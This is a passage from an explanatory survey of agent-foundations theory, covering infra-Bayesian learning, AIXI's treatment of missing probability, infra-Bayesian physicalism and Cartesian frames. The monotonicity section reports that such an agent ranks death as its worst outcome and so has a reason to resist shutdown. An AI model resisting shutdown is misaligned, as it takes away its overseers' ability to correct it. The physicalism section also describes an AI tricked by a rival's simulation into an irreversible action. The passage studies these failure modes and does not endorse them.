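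Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each remembered possibility as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is the weight of the branch the agent is in, and b is the value that the observation has already settled. For any payoff function f, the value of the pair is

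λ · E[f] + b, with the expectation taken under μ

After heads, the copying environment has λ = 0.5 and b = 0.5, and the reversing environment has λ = 0.5 and b = 0.25. An infradistribution is a set of such pairs, and its value for f is the lowest value that any pair gives. The agent rescales the set after each update so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 has value 1. A credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0. If the credal set has only one member, the agent is an ordinary Bayesian.

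Kosoy prefers an equivalent definition that doesn't mention pairs. A probability distribution can be seen as a rule that assigns each payoff function its expected value. Under an ordinary distribution, the value of the average of two payoff functions is the average of their values, but under an infradistribution it may be higher. Suppose again that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.25. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.1 and a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't is worth 0.75, so their average value is 0.425. Holding half of each ticket pays 0.5 whether or not it rains, so the agent values this hedge at 0.5.

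### Missing probability as death, ignorance or contradiction

AIXI's hypotheses contain something like a credal set. Some of its programs get stuck and produce no further output, and AIXI treats the probability they leave unassigned as the chance of receiving no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this the death interpretation. They know of no strong argument that programs tend to get stuck where agents tend to die, and find it just as natural to read the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next.

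In the earlier example, a program gives "rain" and "sun" 0.45 each and otherwise gets stuck. On the death reading, there is a 0.1 chance that the history ends. On the ignorance reading, the missing 0.1 could be split between rain and sun in any way, so the chance of rain lies between 0.45 and 0.55. Wyeth and Hutter generalize this by replacing a semimeasure ν with its core, the credal set of all probability distributions that give every event at least the probability that ν gives it. They calculate values with the Choquet integral, which extends expected value to probabilities that don't add up. For these semimeasures, it equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the core.

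The two readings agree for AIXI in its usual form. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the worst-case value equals AIXI's standard value if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst possible future then gives zero reward at every step, so it has the same value as having no future.

The two readings differ when 0 is not a possible reward. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call perilous, the agent chooses action 1 or 2 on each turn and gets a reward equal to its action, but action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. A reward on turn t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Always choosing 1 has value 1. On the death reading, always choosing 2 has value 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent should choose 1.

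On the ignorance reading, the agent knows that every reward is at least 1, even after the program has stopped making predictions. Wyeth and Hutter note that always choosing 2 is then worth more than 2/3. Their formula gives 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, because the reward on turn t is 2 with probability 2⁻ᵗ and otherwise at least 1, so the agent should now choose 2.

When rewards are negative, the readings differ in the opposite direction. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter found in earlier work that AIXI can become suicidal if every turn brings a loss, because death stops the losses. An agent that expects the worst possible future after the predictions stop has no such reason to make them stop. Its value function is also easier to approximate. If programs can approach the environment and a continuous, nonnegative utility function from below, then a program can approach the value function from below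 too. The standard value function generally lacks this property once rewards can be negative.

Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and suggest there may be a principled way to normalise the probabilities instead. The core is also a narrower kind of belief than a law. It can represent ignorance about everything after a certain point, but not ignorance about one bit combined with certainty that the next is 0.

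Infra-Bayesians read missing probability in a third way, as the probability of a logical contradiction. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a later part of Gelb's introduction, gives the current definitions in terms of losses, so the agent minimises its highest expected loss. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its total may be less than 1. A supracontribution is a closed, convex set of contributions that contains the zero contribution and, for each contribution in the set, every smaller one. Missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so it counts as the best possible outcome, whereas in AIXI it counts as the worst.

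This lets the agent handle a predictor without a special kind of environment. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the opaque box. Otherwise the opaque box is empty. The agent's law allows either prediction, but if the agent acts against the prediction, the total probability falls to zero. Missing probability counts as no loss, so a wrong prediction is never the worst case. Taking only the opaque box is then worth $1 million and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

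Kosoy told Filan that the method fails if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of happening. In one variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw that box full. An agent that would take both never sees a full box, so nothing ever contradicts a prediction about what it would do if it saw one.

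### What the guarantees add to classical learning theory

Learning theorists measure success by regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best policy for the true hypothesis would have achieved. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing policies brings the average regret per turn towards zero under every hypothesis in the class, as the agent is given more time. Infra-Bayesian theory uses the same definition, but its hypotheses are laws, and the value of a policy under a law is what it achieves in the worst case the law allows.

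A sceptic can object that this adds little, because low regret is compatible with very silly behaviour. Suppose a person loses 10 on each rainy day, whatever they do, and can also throw away a coin worth 1. Under each of their hypotheses, every day has the same chance of rain, independently of the other days. Suppose their policy is to throw away a coin every day for as long as sun and rain strictly alternate. Under each hypothesis the pattern soon breaks, and the policy wastes little more than two coins on average, so its regret is low across the whole class. But in a town where the weather always alternates, the person throws away a coin every day forever.

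Credal sets of daily rain chances do not rule this policy out. If the set includes every chance from 0 to 1, the worst case is rain every day, which brings a loss of 10 a day and breaks the pattern at once. Alternating weather would bring a loss of only 5 a day from rain and 1 from coins. The wasted coins therefore never affect the worst case, so they don't count as regret.

The reply is that the agent can also consider laws such as "every second day is dry". Under this law a sensible policy loses at most 5 a day on average, while the coin-throwing policy can lose 6, so its regret is high. The law doesn't have to describe the remaining days. Suppose it rains on 90% of them, in a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent, and a policy throws away coins as long as the weather follows that pattern exactly. This policy loses 4.5 a day to rain and 1 in coins, which is more than 5, so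 the same law rules it out too. A class of complete descriptions that all make the pattern improbable would allow this policy.

But if it rains on only half of the remaining days, the same waste brings the total to 3.5, and the law no longer rules it out. Infra-Bayesian guarantees therefore go beyond the classical ones, but they protect the agent only if its laws account for most of what goes well. To address this, Kosoy proposes giving the agent many laws, so that it can learn and exploit whichever hold. It remains open whether a manageable collection would be tight enough for the real world. A learner that always follows the best policy for some law that still fits the evidence would throw coins away only if that policy called for it, but a bound on regret does not require agents to learn that way.

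Classical methods can also do better than Kosoy's example suggests. A normalised universal mixture learns that every second bit is 0, whatever the other bits are, by a 2011 theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane. Neither theory offers guarantees when a single mistake can be permanent. For example, turning left on the first day might lead to endless reward in one environment and endless loss in another, while turning right does the reverse. No policy has low regret in both environments. Replacing environments with laws doesn't help, because each of these environments is also a law.

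### The first experiments

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. They tested it mainly on bandits, repeated choices between options, or "arms", with uncertain payoffs. As a check, they gave it a single pair (λμ, b) in four ordinary two-armed bandits, and it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

In Aryal and colleagues' second test, the chance of a reward of 1 could change every turn, anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one corner of the allowed range. The first arm is better in only one corner, where its chance is 0.7 and the second arm's is 0.4. Choosing the first arm can lose up to 0.5 in expected reward per turn, while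 choosing the second can lose up to 0.3. But they acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also choose the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also didn't learn anything, and would have stayed with the second arm even if the first had kept giving more reward.

They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box, a possible $10 in the opaque box, and predictors of varying accuracy. Taking one box is better if the accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent switched at that threshold. But they had given it the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so again it had nothing to learn. Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box above 0.55.

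In the "trap bandit", the agent did have to learn which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had no prior probability for the world being risky, while each Bayesian agent started with one that was either accurate or very inaccurate. Some Bayesian agents were greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, which picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acts as if it were true.

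| Worlds | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
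| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with an accurate prior, and far better than the Bayesians with an inaccurate one. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian. The infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm gives a reward more often, then avoids that arm in case it is the trap. In a safe world, this adds 0.4 to its regret each turn, or 39.6 over 99 turns.

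The trap bandit compares a cautious rule with a bad prior. It does not test nonrealizability, because the Bayesian agents always gave the true kind of world some probability. None of the bandits has states that carry over from one turn to the next, so no action changes what the agent can do later. Aryal and colleagues used only small sets of hypotheses, and note that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time, which is too fast to establish learnability.

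## What if the world is made of computations and the agent must be found in it?

Infra-Bayesianism still places the agent outside its environment. Orseau and Ring (2012) drop this separation in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They worry that an agent may take large risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its computer or memory.

They begin by moving the agent's code and memory into the environment, which can read and rewrite both, while a separate machine with unlimited computing power still works out what the code does. This change alone means that no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For every agent there is an environment that checks for that agent's code, always gives it a reward of 0, and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

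Next they remove the separate machine, so that the universe itself computes the agent. We can picture the universe as a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. One tape holds the agent, and the machine uses it like any other tape. If πₜ stands for the contents of that tape at step t, the value of what has happened so far is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over all possible contents πₜ

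Here ρ is the probability that the universe writes πₜ next, u is a utility between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t. The formula contains no actions or percepts. The best agent is the highest-value initial content π₁ within some maximum length. The only choice left is which π₁ the programmers write, and they are also part of the universe.

Orseau and Ring give an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The programmers fill in a small square. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", survives, and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so the best initial square may be one that detects and avoids them. Unlike a theory of histories, this theory can also describe lightning that changes how a person makes decisions, because the lightning is just another change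 to the tape.

But the formula ranks every possible pattern, whether or not it resembles an agent. If the utility function counts the live cells in the whole grid, as Orseau and Ring allow, the best square might be one that spreads as fast as possible and never detects or decides anything. Such cases support Wyeth and Hutter's complaint that the model assumes too little. Orseau and Ring leave open which part of the computation is the agent and where the agent ends. They can do so because the programmers put the agent in a known place at a known time. An agent that does not know where it is would have to find itself, and infra-Bayesian physicalism is a theory of how it could.

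### What the boundary costs

AIXI and infra-Bayesianism both separate the agent from its environment, a division Kosoy and Appel call the "cartesian cybernetic framework". The laws of physics don't specify what the agent's camera records, so to predict the agent's observations, a hypothesis also needs bridge rules, which translate quantum fields into pixels and the agent's commands into movements of matter. Kosoy and Appel suspect that these rules take more bits to describe than the laws of physics do. If so, a preference for short programs differs from the physicist's preference for simple laws.

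One answer is that the extra length hardly matters, because an AIXI-style learner makes up for a thousand extra bits after a limited number of wrong predictions. Kosoy and Appel reply that practical learners can make far more mistakes. For example, an agent guessing a password, told only whether each guess is right, needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the password's length.

The boundary also makes some strange hypotheses look plausible. One is that physics stays the same until every pixel of the agent's camera is black, perhaps because someone throws a towel over it, and then a constant of nature doubles. This hypothesis is only slightly longer than ordinary physics plus bridge rules, because "every pixel is black" is a short description of a percept, so AIXI gives it a fair amount of weight. In the language of physics it is very long, because it must specify one particular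 camera among all the matter in the universe. As Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a scientist would discard it immediately.

Kosoy and Appel fear that another agent could exploit this weakness. They imagine a superintelligent agent, Mu, in a hypothetical universe. Mu simulates the surroundings of Kappa, an AI in our universe, and designs the simulation to have very short bridge rules. Kappa then becomes almost certain that it is in the simulation. Mu can make the simulation depart from our world at a moment when Kappa will respond by doing something irreversible that Mu wants. Kosoy and Appel say that under physicalism such attacks remain possible, but the hypothesis that Kappa is in the simulation loses its overwhelming advantage.

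### Beliefs about programs and physical states

A physicalist hypothesis uses two sets. The first contains the possible physical states, each of which can describe the whole universe across all of time. This set can differ between hypotheses, so one may describe particles and another fields. The second set contains what Kosoy and Appel call computational universes, each of which assigns an output to every program on a list, correctly or not. For example, 7 × 9 is 63 in one computational universe and 42 in another. A program that never stops also gets an output, which causes no problem because no observation can ever contradict it.

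The hypothesis is a joint belief about the two sets, in the form of a supracontribution. It can express that a screen shows whatever a certain program outputs, while leaving the output completely unspecified.

In one example, two programs each output 0 or 1, so there are four computational universes, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The left digit is program 1's output and the right digit is program 2's. The physical universe is a screen showing one digit. Under the hypothesis, the screen shows program 1's output, and nothing more is known. A screen showing 0 is then compatible with 00 and 01, and a screen showing 1 with 10 and 11.

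The bridge transform determines which programs the universe runs. Kosoy's informal test is whether the physical world would look different if the program had a different output. To make this precise, the transform takes each pair of a computational universe y and a physical state x and adds a set α of the computational universes that x leaves open. If all members of α agree on a program's output, the universe runs that program. If α includes a computational universe for every combination of outputs the program could have, with the rest held fixed, the universe doesn't run it.

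A contribution over triples (y, α, x) belongs to the transform if it passes two tests:

- Every y with nonzero probability is a member of its own α.
- Take any function s that turns computational universes into computational universes. Replace each y by s(y), delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The original hypothesis must allow the result.

In other words, we may change the outputs of programs as we like within α, and the physical state must still fit. Suppose the screen shows 0 and α is {00, 10}. Changing 00 to 10 stays within α, but the hypothesis rules out 10 with a screen showing 0, so this α fails. The following sets pass:

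| Screen | α | Programs the universe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {00, 01} | Program 1 only |
| 0 | {00} or {01} | Both |
| 1 | {10, 11} | Program 1 only |
| 1 | {10} or {11} | Both |

So program 1 certainly runs, and program 2 may or may not. The transform never rules out that a program is running. Kosoy and Appel accept this because a closer look at the universe might reveal a small detail that depends on program 2, such as a tiny light behind the screen. They want a more detailed description to narrow the possibilities and never add new ones.

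A program can also run with some probability. Suppose there is only one program, and the screen shows 1 with probability 0.9 if the program's output is 1 and 0.3 if its output is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 on the digit 1 and by 0.1 on the digit 0. Kosoy and Appel prove that the chance that the program isn't running is at most the total overlap, here 0.4.

The transform needs the sets of distributions from infra-Bayesianism. Suppose the hypothesis were a single distribution that gave each of the four computational universes a probability of 1/4. The set {00, 01} would fail, because changing 01 to 00 would raise the probability of 00 to 1/2, and the hypothesis allows only 1/4. In any member of the transform whose probabilities add up to 1, each α would contain only one computational universe, so both programs would always run. Kosoy concludes that asking whether the universe is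 running a program makes sense only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the program's result.

When the agent has several hypotheses, the order of transforming and mixing them matters, as it does with joint AIXI. Suppose one hypothesis is that the screen shows a program's output and another is that it shows the opposite. The program runs under both. But if the agent first mixes them half and half, each digit can be equally likely to appear whatever the program outputs, and the transform no longer guarantees that the program runs. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis separately and then mix the results.

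### Finding the agent by its source code

An agent's source code takes a history as input and returns an action, so for each history there is a program on the list. In the seen-weather version of the umbrella situation, program 1 runs the person's source code on rain and program 2 runs it on sun. Each returns 1 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for leaving it. The four computational universes are then the person's four policies. A street where someone either has an umbrella or doesn't takes the place of the screen.

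If the street depends on program 1, the universe runs the person's source code on the input "rain". On this theory, that is what it means for the hypothesis to predict that the person sees rain. The theory needs no rule connecting raindrops to the person's eyes, and the person needs to know only their own source code. AIXI takes percepts as primitive, but here the agent looks for them in a description of the world.

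An agent can largely ignore a hypothesis under which the universe never runs the agent's code, because its decisions would make no difference there. Hypotheses that make the agent's existence more likely therefore have more influence on what it does. This lets a physicalist agent count the fact that evolution explains its existence as a reason to favour evolution.

The theory doesn't count how many copies of an agent have the same history. Kosoy defends this to Filan with examples. Two servers in different rooms that run the same AI look like two copies. It is less clear whether there are two if the servers stand side by side, or if one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. She sees no general way to decide what counts as a separate copy, so in her theory the universe either runs the code on a given input or doesn't, perhaps with some probability.

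Kosoy and Appel still make some assumptions about the agent. They fix a set of actions and a set of observations, and the agent must be able to trust its memory and its computer. Most importantly, they take the agent's source code as given, whereas AIXI takes the boundary between agent and environment as given. They see no obvious way to define a physicalist AIXI, partly because their measure of intelligence applies only to agents that have a program.

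This affects how a theory treats a case where lightning changes the way a person makes decisions. Orseau and Ring still count whatever is on the tape afterwards towards the value, but for a physicalist, the universe has stopped running the old source code and started running something else. Kosoy accepts this, and told Filan that modification is a special case of destruction.

Another objection is that the transform may not find anything objective. If a hypothesis includes the output of a program, the transform counts that program as running, so what runs seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent's knowledge is part of the physical universe. If another agent knows that the first is rational and will learn the output, it must agree that the program runs. They suggest investigating this possibility but haven't proved a theorem about it.

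### What a physicalist agent can want

An agent that wants diamonds needs a goal that still applies when its theory of physics changes. A definition of diamonds in terms of atoms may no longer apply once the agent adopts a hypothesis about quantum fields. Since each hypothesis can have its own physical states, Kosoy and Appel define loss functions on the other two items, the outputs of programs and the set α. A selfish agent cares about the histories on which the universe runs its code. A diamond maximizer cares whether the universe runs a simulation that contains diamonds, in some chosen theory of physics.

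For a single hypothesis Θ, the agent gives a policy π the loss

L(π, Θ) = max E[L(y, α)], over the members of the bridge transform of Θ in which its source code acts as π does

and it chooses the policy with the lowest loss, after averaging over hypotheses if it has several. The source code has to match π only on histories that the universe really runs. Otherwise the agent would have to answer for copies of itself with false memories, and it couldn't learn from experience.

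When combined with a transform that never rules a program out, this formula has the odd consequence that the agent's aversion to a program running never affects its decisions. Suppose program 2 in the example simulates a person in pain, and the agent's loss is 1 if that program runs and 0 if it doesn't. The worst case always includes a set such as {00}, in which both programs run, so the loss is 1 whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel prove in general that any loss function can be replaced, without changing the agent's choices, by one that never rises when the universe runs more programs. They call this requirement the monotonicity principle.

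Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The principle requires

L(neither) ≥ L(red only) ≥ L(both), and L(neither) ≥ L(green only) ≥ L(both)

Even if the red room is a torture chamber, the agent must consider being tortured there at least as good as never existing. If it is already in the green room, it cannot object to a second version of itself in the red one. Death is the worst outcome for such an agent, and Kosoy and Appel note that this gives it a reason to resist being shut down. Two monotonic agents also can't have exactly opposite goals about which programs run, so the principle is a problem for safety methods that set two AIs against each other in a zero-sum debate.

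Readers objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death or the destruction of the universe. Asked how the theory could then describe humans, Kosoy replied that she didn't know. She and Appel offer four possibilities, starting with the one they find most plausible:

- Humans aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so.
- Something is wrong with the mathematics.
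- No agent can be certain that death is the end, so one that prefers death to torture may simply expect a tolerable afterlife.
- The principle is right, and we should accept its consequences.

The suggestion about an afterlife keeps the principle by treating a preference as a belief, but many people who would choose death over torture would deny having that belief. If humans aren't physicalists, the theory may still describe an ideal agent, but an AI built on it would need another way to represent what humans want.

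Kosoy and Appel also argue that the practical harm might be small. An AI with a monotonic version of its user's goals would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but something else has probably gone badly wrong by then. It might also create several disconnected worlds, one good and the others terrible. They see little reason for an AI to do this, though nothing in its loss function would discourage it. They admit they may have overlooked other failures. About a year later, Kosoy still called monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew of required accepting something strange.

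### The 2025 revision

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which credits Kosoy with all of its mathematics, removes the principle by replacing the transform with a "conservative" one, which starts from only those members of the old transform that run as little as possible. In the example with two programs, it keeps {00, 01} when the screen shows 0 and {10, 11} when it shows 1. Program 1 runs and program 2 doesn't, so an agent can now prefer that program 2 not run and act on that preference. A selfish agent also no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy alone.

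The revision also makes programs more clearly the primitive objects. Its central notion is a computationalist hypothesis, a belief about only program outputs and α. Physical states are used only to derive these hypotheses. The main condition is that an agent with such a belief cannot be certain of a program's output unless the program runs. For example, the agent can't be sure that 7 × 9 = 63 in a universe where nothing depends on the answer.

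The drawback of the conservative transform is that learning more can add possibilities. Suppose there is one program, and the physical universe has only one possible state. If the agent knows nothing about the program's output or its connection to physics, the conservative transform returns only the answer that the program isn't running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform returns the answer that the program is running, which it had previously excluded. The old transform allows both answers at the start.

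Kosoy and Appel considered this repair in 2021 and described it as an easy way to escape monotonicity, but set it aside because they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* does not settle whether they were right, and names the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Such a theory would need a definition of regret specific to physicalism, and then a proof that some physicalist agent can keep its regret low.

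## What does a theory assume when it starts from a choice between options?

Kosoy and Appel's physicalist agent must use its own source code to locate itself in the world. Cartesian frames require neither source code nor a stream of percepts. Garrabrant hopes to derive inputs, outputs and time from a table of options, whereas a theory of histories assumes all three.

A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds W consists of a set A of agent options, a set E of environment options, and a function that assigns a world a · e to each pair of options a in A and e in E. If A and E are finite, we can draw the frame as a matrix with a row for each agent option and a column for each environment option. Game theorists use similar matrices, but with payoffs as entries instead of worlds. Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces, and Garrabrant renamed them because he interprets them as descriptions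 of agency.

If the person in the umbrella situation can't see the weather, the frame has two rows:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | rain, umbrella | sun, umbrella |
| Leave | rain, no umbrella | sun, no umbrella |

If the person sees the weather first, it has four:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | rain, umbrella | sun, umbrella |
| Never carry | rain, no umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
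| Carry only in rain | rain, umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
| Carry only in sun | rain, no umbrella | sun, umbrella |

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes the rows as ways the agent can choose to be, and avoids calling them actions. "Carry only in rain" is not a movement the person makes at one moment. A single row can also cover a long stretch of time, such as pressing a button every day for five years. The matrix does not mark any row as more basic than the others. We can build the last two rows from the first two, or the first two from the last two, just as we can define matching the weather in terms of carrying, or carrying in terms of matching the weather.

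Two rows that give the same world in every column count as one row, and the same goes for columns. For instance, the person could carry the umbrella in either hand, but the worlds above record only the weather and the umbrella, so both ways of carrying it belong to one row. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that if two acts always have the same outcomes, they are the same act as far as the agent is concerned. They call two frames biextensionally equivalent if removing the duplicates makes them the same, apart from the names of the rows and columns.

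The number of options therefore depends on how much detail the worlds contain. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, an agent can ask for chocolate or not. Each of the four columns is a possible set of available snacks: only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. The agent gets chocolate if it asks and chocolate is available, and otherwise gets the fruit. If the worlds record which snack the agent eats, all four columns differ. If they record only how much the agent enjoys it, 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, only two distinct columns remain, because the kind of fruit no longer matters.

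### What an agent controls and what it observes

A property is a set of worlds, such as the two in which it rains. An agent can ensure a property if some row lies entirely inside the set, and prevent it if some row lies entirely outside. It controls the property if it can do both.

In the unseen-weather matrix, every world in the "carry" row has an umbrella and no world in the "leave" row does, so the person controls whether they have one. They can't ensure rain, because each row contains a world without it. In the seen-weather matrix, the person also controls whether the umbrella matches the weather, since "carry only in rain" ensures a match and "carry only in sun" prevents one. If we added a column in which a meteor strikes before the person is born, they would no longer control either of these things, because every row would contain the meteor world.

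Frames use this definition in place of outputs. In a theory of histories, the agent's set of actions has to be fixed in advance, so whoever applies the theory must choose whether a speaker's output is the movement of their mouth or the words they say. A frame can include both among the properties the speaker controls, along with any effects the speaker can both ensure and prevent.

The theory uses a definition of observation in place of inputs. An agent observes a property if it can make its choices depend in every possible way on whether the property holds. More exactly, for any two rows, the agent must have a third row for the policy "if the property holds, do as in the first row, and otherwise do as in the second". In each column, if the world in the third row has the property, it must be the same as the world in the first row, and otherwise it must be the same as the world in the second.

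The person in the unseen-weather matrix does not observe rain, because the matrix has no row for "if it rains, carry, and otherwise leave", which would have an umbrella in rain and none in sun. The seen-weather matrix has a row for every combination of choices for rain and sun, so there the person does observe rain. Garrabrant also builds this matrix from two smaller ones, one with only the rain column and one with only the sun column, each with the rows "carry" and "leave". Each option in the combined matrix pairs a choice for rain with a choice for sun, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 rows.

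An agent that observes two properties also observes whether both hold, whether at least one holds, and whether either fails. The theory thus does not distinguish what the agent senses from what follows logically from it.

The definition does not allow partial observation. Suppose we delete the foolish row, "carry only in sun". The person can still carry the umbrella exactly when it rains, but no longer observes rain, because the policy "if it rains, leave the umbrella, and otherwise carry it" is missing. Observation in this theory is therefore a freedom to respond, and someone who receives perfect information but lacks one possible response does not observe.

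Whether an agent observes something also depends on how much detail the worlds include. Suppose they recorded which of the four policies the person had adopted, as well as the weather and the umbrella. "Carry only in rain" and "always carry" would then lead to different worlds even in rain, because the recorded policies would differ. No row could match one policy in rain and a different one in sun, so the person wouldn't observe the weather, even though only the description had changed. A complete physical description would presumably record the policy, since a brain that is ready to respond to rain differs from one that isn't. An agent with a real choice can observe something only in a description that leaves out some differences of this kind.

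*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* lists three things as basic: the agent's ability to choose freely between options, the collection of ways those options might lead to histories of the world, and a rule for when two such histories count as the same.

### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

In any frame with at least one column, no property is both controlled and observed. The proof takes a few steps:

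1. Suppose the agent controls a property. Then it has a row, call it "yes", in which every world has the property, and a row "no" in which no world does.
2. Suppose it also observes the property. Then it has a row for the policy "if the property holds, do as in 'no', and otherwise do as in 'yes'".
3. Pick any column and look at the world this policy gives there.
4. If that world has the property, the policy must have copied "no". But no world in "no" has the property.
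5. If that world lacks the property, the policy must have copied "yes". But every world in "yes" has the property.
6. Both cases are impossible, so the agent has no such row.

In the umbrella example, the policy would be "leave the umbrella if I am carrying it, and carry it if I am not". In his Alignment Newsletter summary of the theory, Rohin Shah compares the contradiction to the sentence "this sentence is false".

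The argument needs only one column in which the agent's choice affects whether the property holds. An agent can therefore observe a property only if each column fixes whether it holds, whatever the agent does. This condition isn't sufficient, because each column of the unseen-weather matrix fixes the weather and the person still can't respond to it.

The theorem has odd consequences in extreme cases. If all four umbrella worlds are in a single row, with a column for each, the agent has only one option, so it controls nothing, yet it observes everything. If they are in a single column, with a row for each, the agent can bring about any of the four worlds but observes only trivial properties, such as those that hold in all four.

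Garrabrant concedes that this is counterintuitive, since most people would call an agent with no influence blind and an all-powerful one all-seeing. He answers that in a theory about choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can make its choices depend on. An agent with only one option has every conditional policy, because every such policy selects that option. This use of "observe" is consistent, but it implies that a stone observes everything, and that an agent can observe a property without knowing anything about it.

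### Morphisms and subagents

The theory compares frames over the same worlds by means of morphisms. Let C be a frame with agent options A and environment options E, and let D be a frame with agent options B and environment options F. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions. The function g turns each option in A into an option in B, and h turns each option in F into an option in E, so that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, for every a in A and every f in F

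where · is the function of frame C and ⋆ is the function of frame D. We can translate D's column into C and find the world there, or translate C's row into D and find the world there, and the result must be the same. Shah calls a morphism an interface that lets C's agent act in place of D's. Garrabrant adds that if there is a morphism from C to D, D's agent is at least as strong as C's.

There is a morphism from the unseen-weather frame to the seen-weather frame. It maps "carry" to "always carry" and "leave" to "never carry", and keeps the weather the same. No morphism goes in the other direction, because "carry only in rain" matches neither row of the unseen-weather frame.

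A subagent is an agent whose effect on the world runs wholly through the options of a larger agent. To make this precise, Garrabrant and colleagues use an extra frame Z, in which the larger agent's options take the place of worlds. The rows of Z are the subagent's options, and its columns are everything else that helps to decide what the larger agent does. Each cell of Z therefore contains a row of the larger agent's frame D. Choosing a column of D as well then gives a world:

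(row of Z · column of Z) ⋆ column of D

This makes a new frame. Its rows are the rows of Z, and each of its columns is a pair of a column of Z and a column of D. C's agent is a subagent of D's agent if the new frame is equivalent to C for some Z.

Shah illustrates this with two players, Alice and Bob, who can each press a big red button. The worlds record only whether anyone pressed it. As a team, Alice and Bob have two options, to press or not to press, and their environment has a single column. From Alice's point of view, Bob is part of the environment:

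| | Bob presses | Bob doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| Alice doesn't press | pressed | not pressed |

This table is the frame Z if its cells are options for the team, and Alice's own frame if they are worlds. Since the team's environment has only one column, combining Z with the team's frame gives Alice's frame, so Alice is a subagent of the team. Although the team controls the button, Alice controls nothing, because she can ensure that someone presses it but can't prevent it from being pressed.

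Shah points out that we can't reconstruct the team's frame from the players' frames. Alice's frame shows that something in her environment can press the button, and Bob's frame shows the same about his. In each case, that could be the other player, but it could also be a third person, Charlie. If the worlds recorded who pressed the button, the two frames would be enough.

Game theory normally divides the world into separate players, so it has no good way to treat both a company and its sales department as agents. AIXI has the same difficulty because it has only one agent. Frames for the company, the department and one of its salespeople can all describe the same worlds, and the definition of a subagent relates them to one another.

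The same definition covers an agent before and after it makes a commitment. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a driver who can take a seaside road, a highway or a country road. If she commits to avoiding the country road, she has fewer rows and the same columns, and her later self is a subagent of her earlier one. They prove that we can explain any subagent by combining commitment with membership in a team. The larger agent first commits to some of its options, and the subagent is then one member of a team that chooses among those options.

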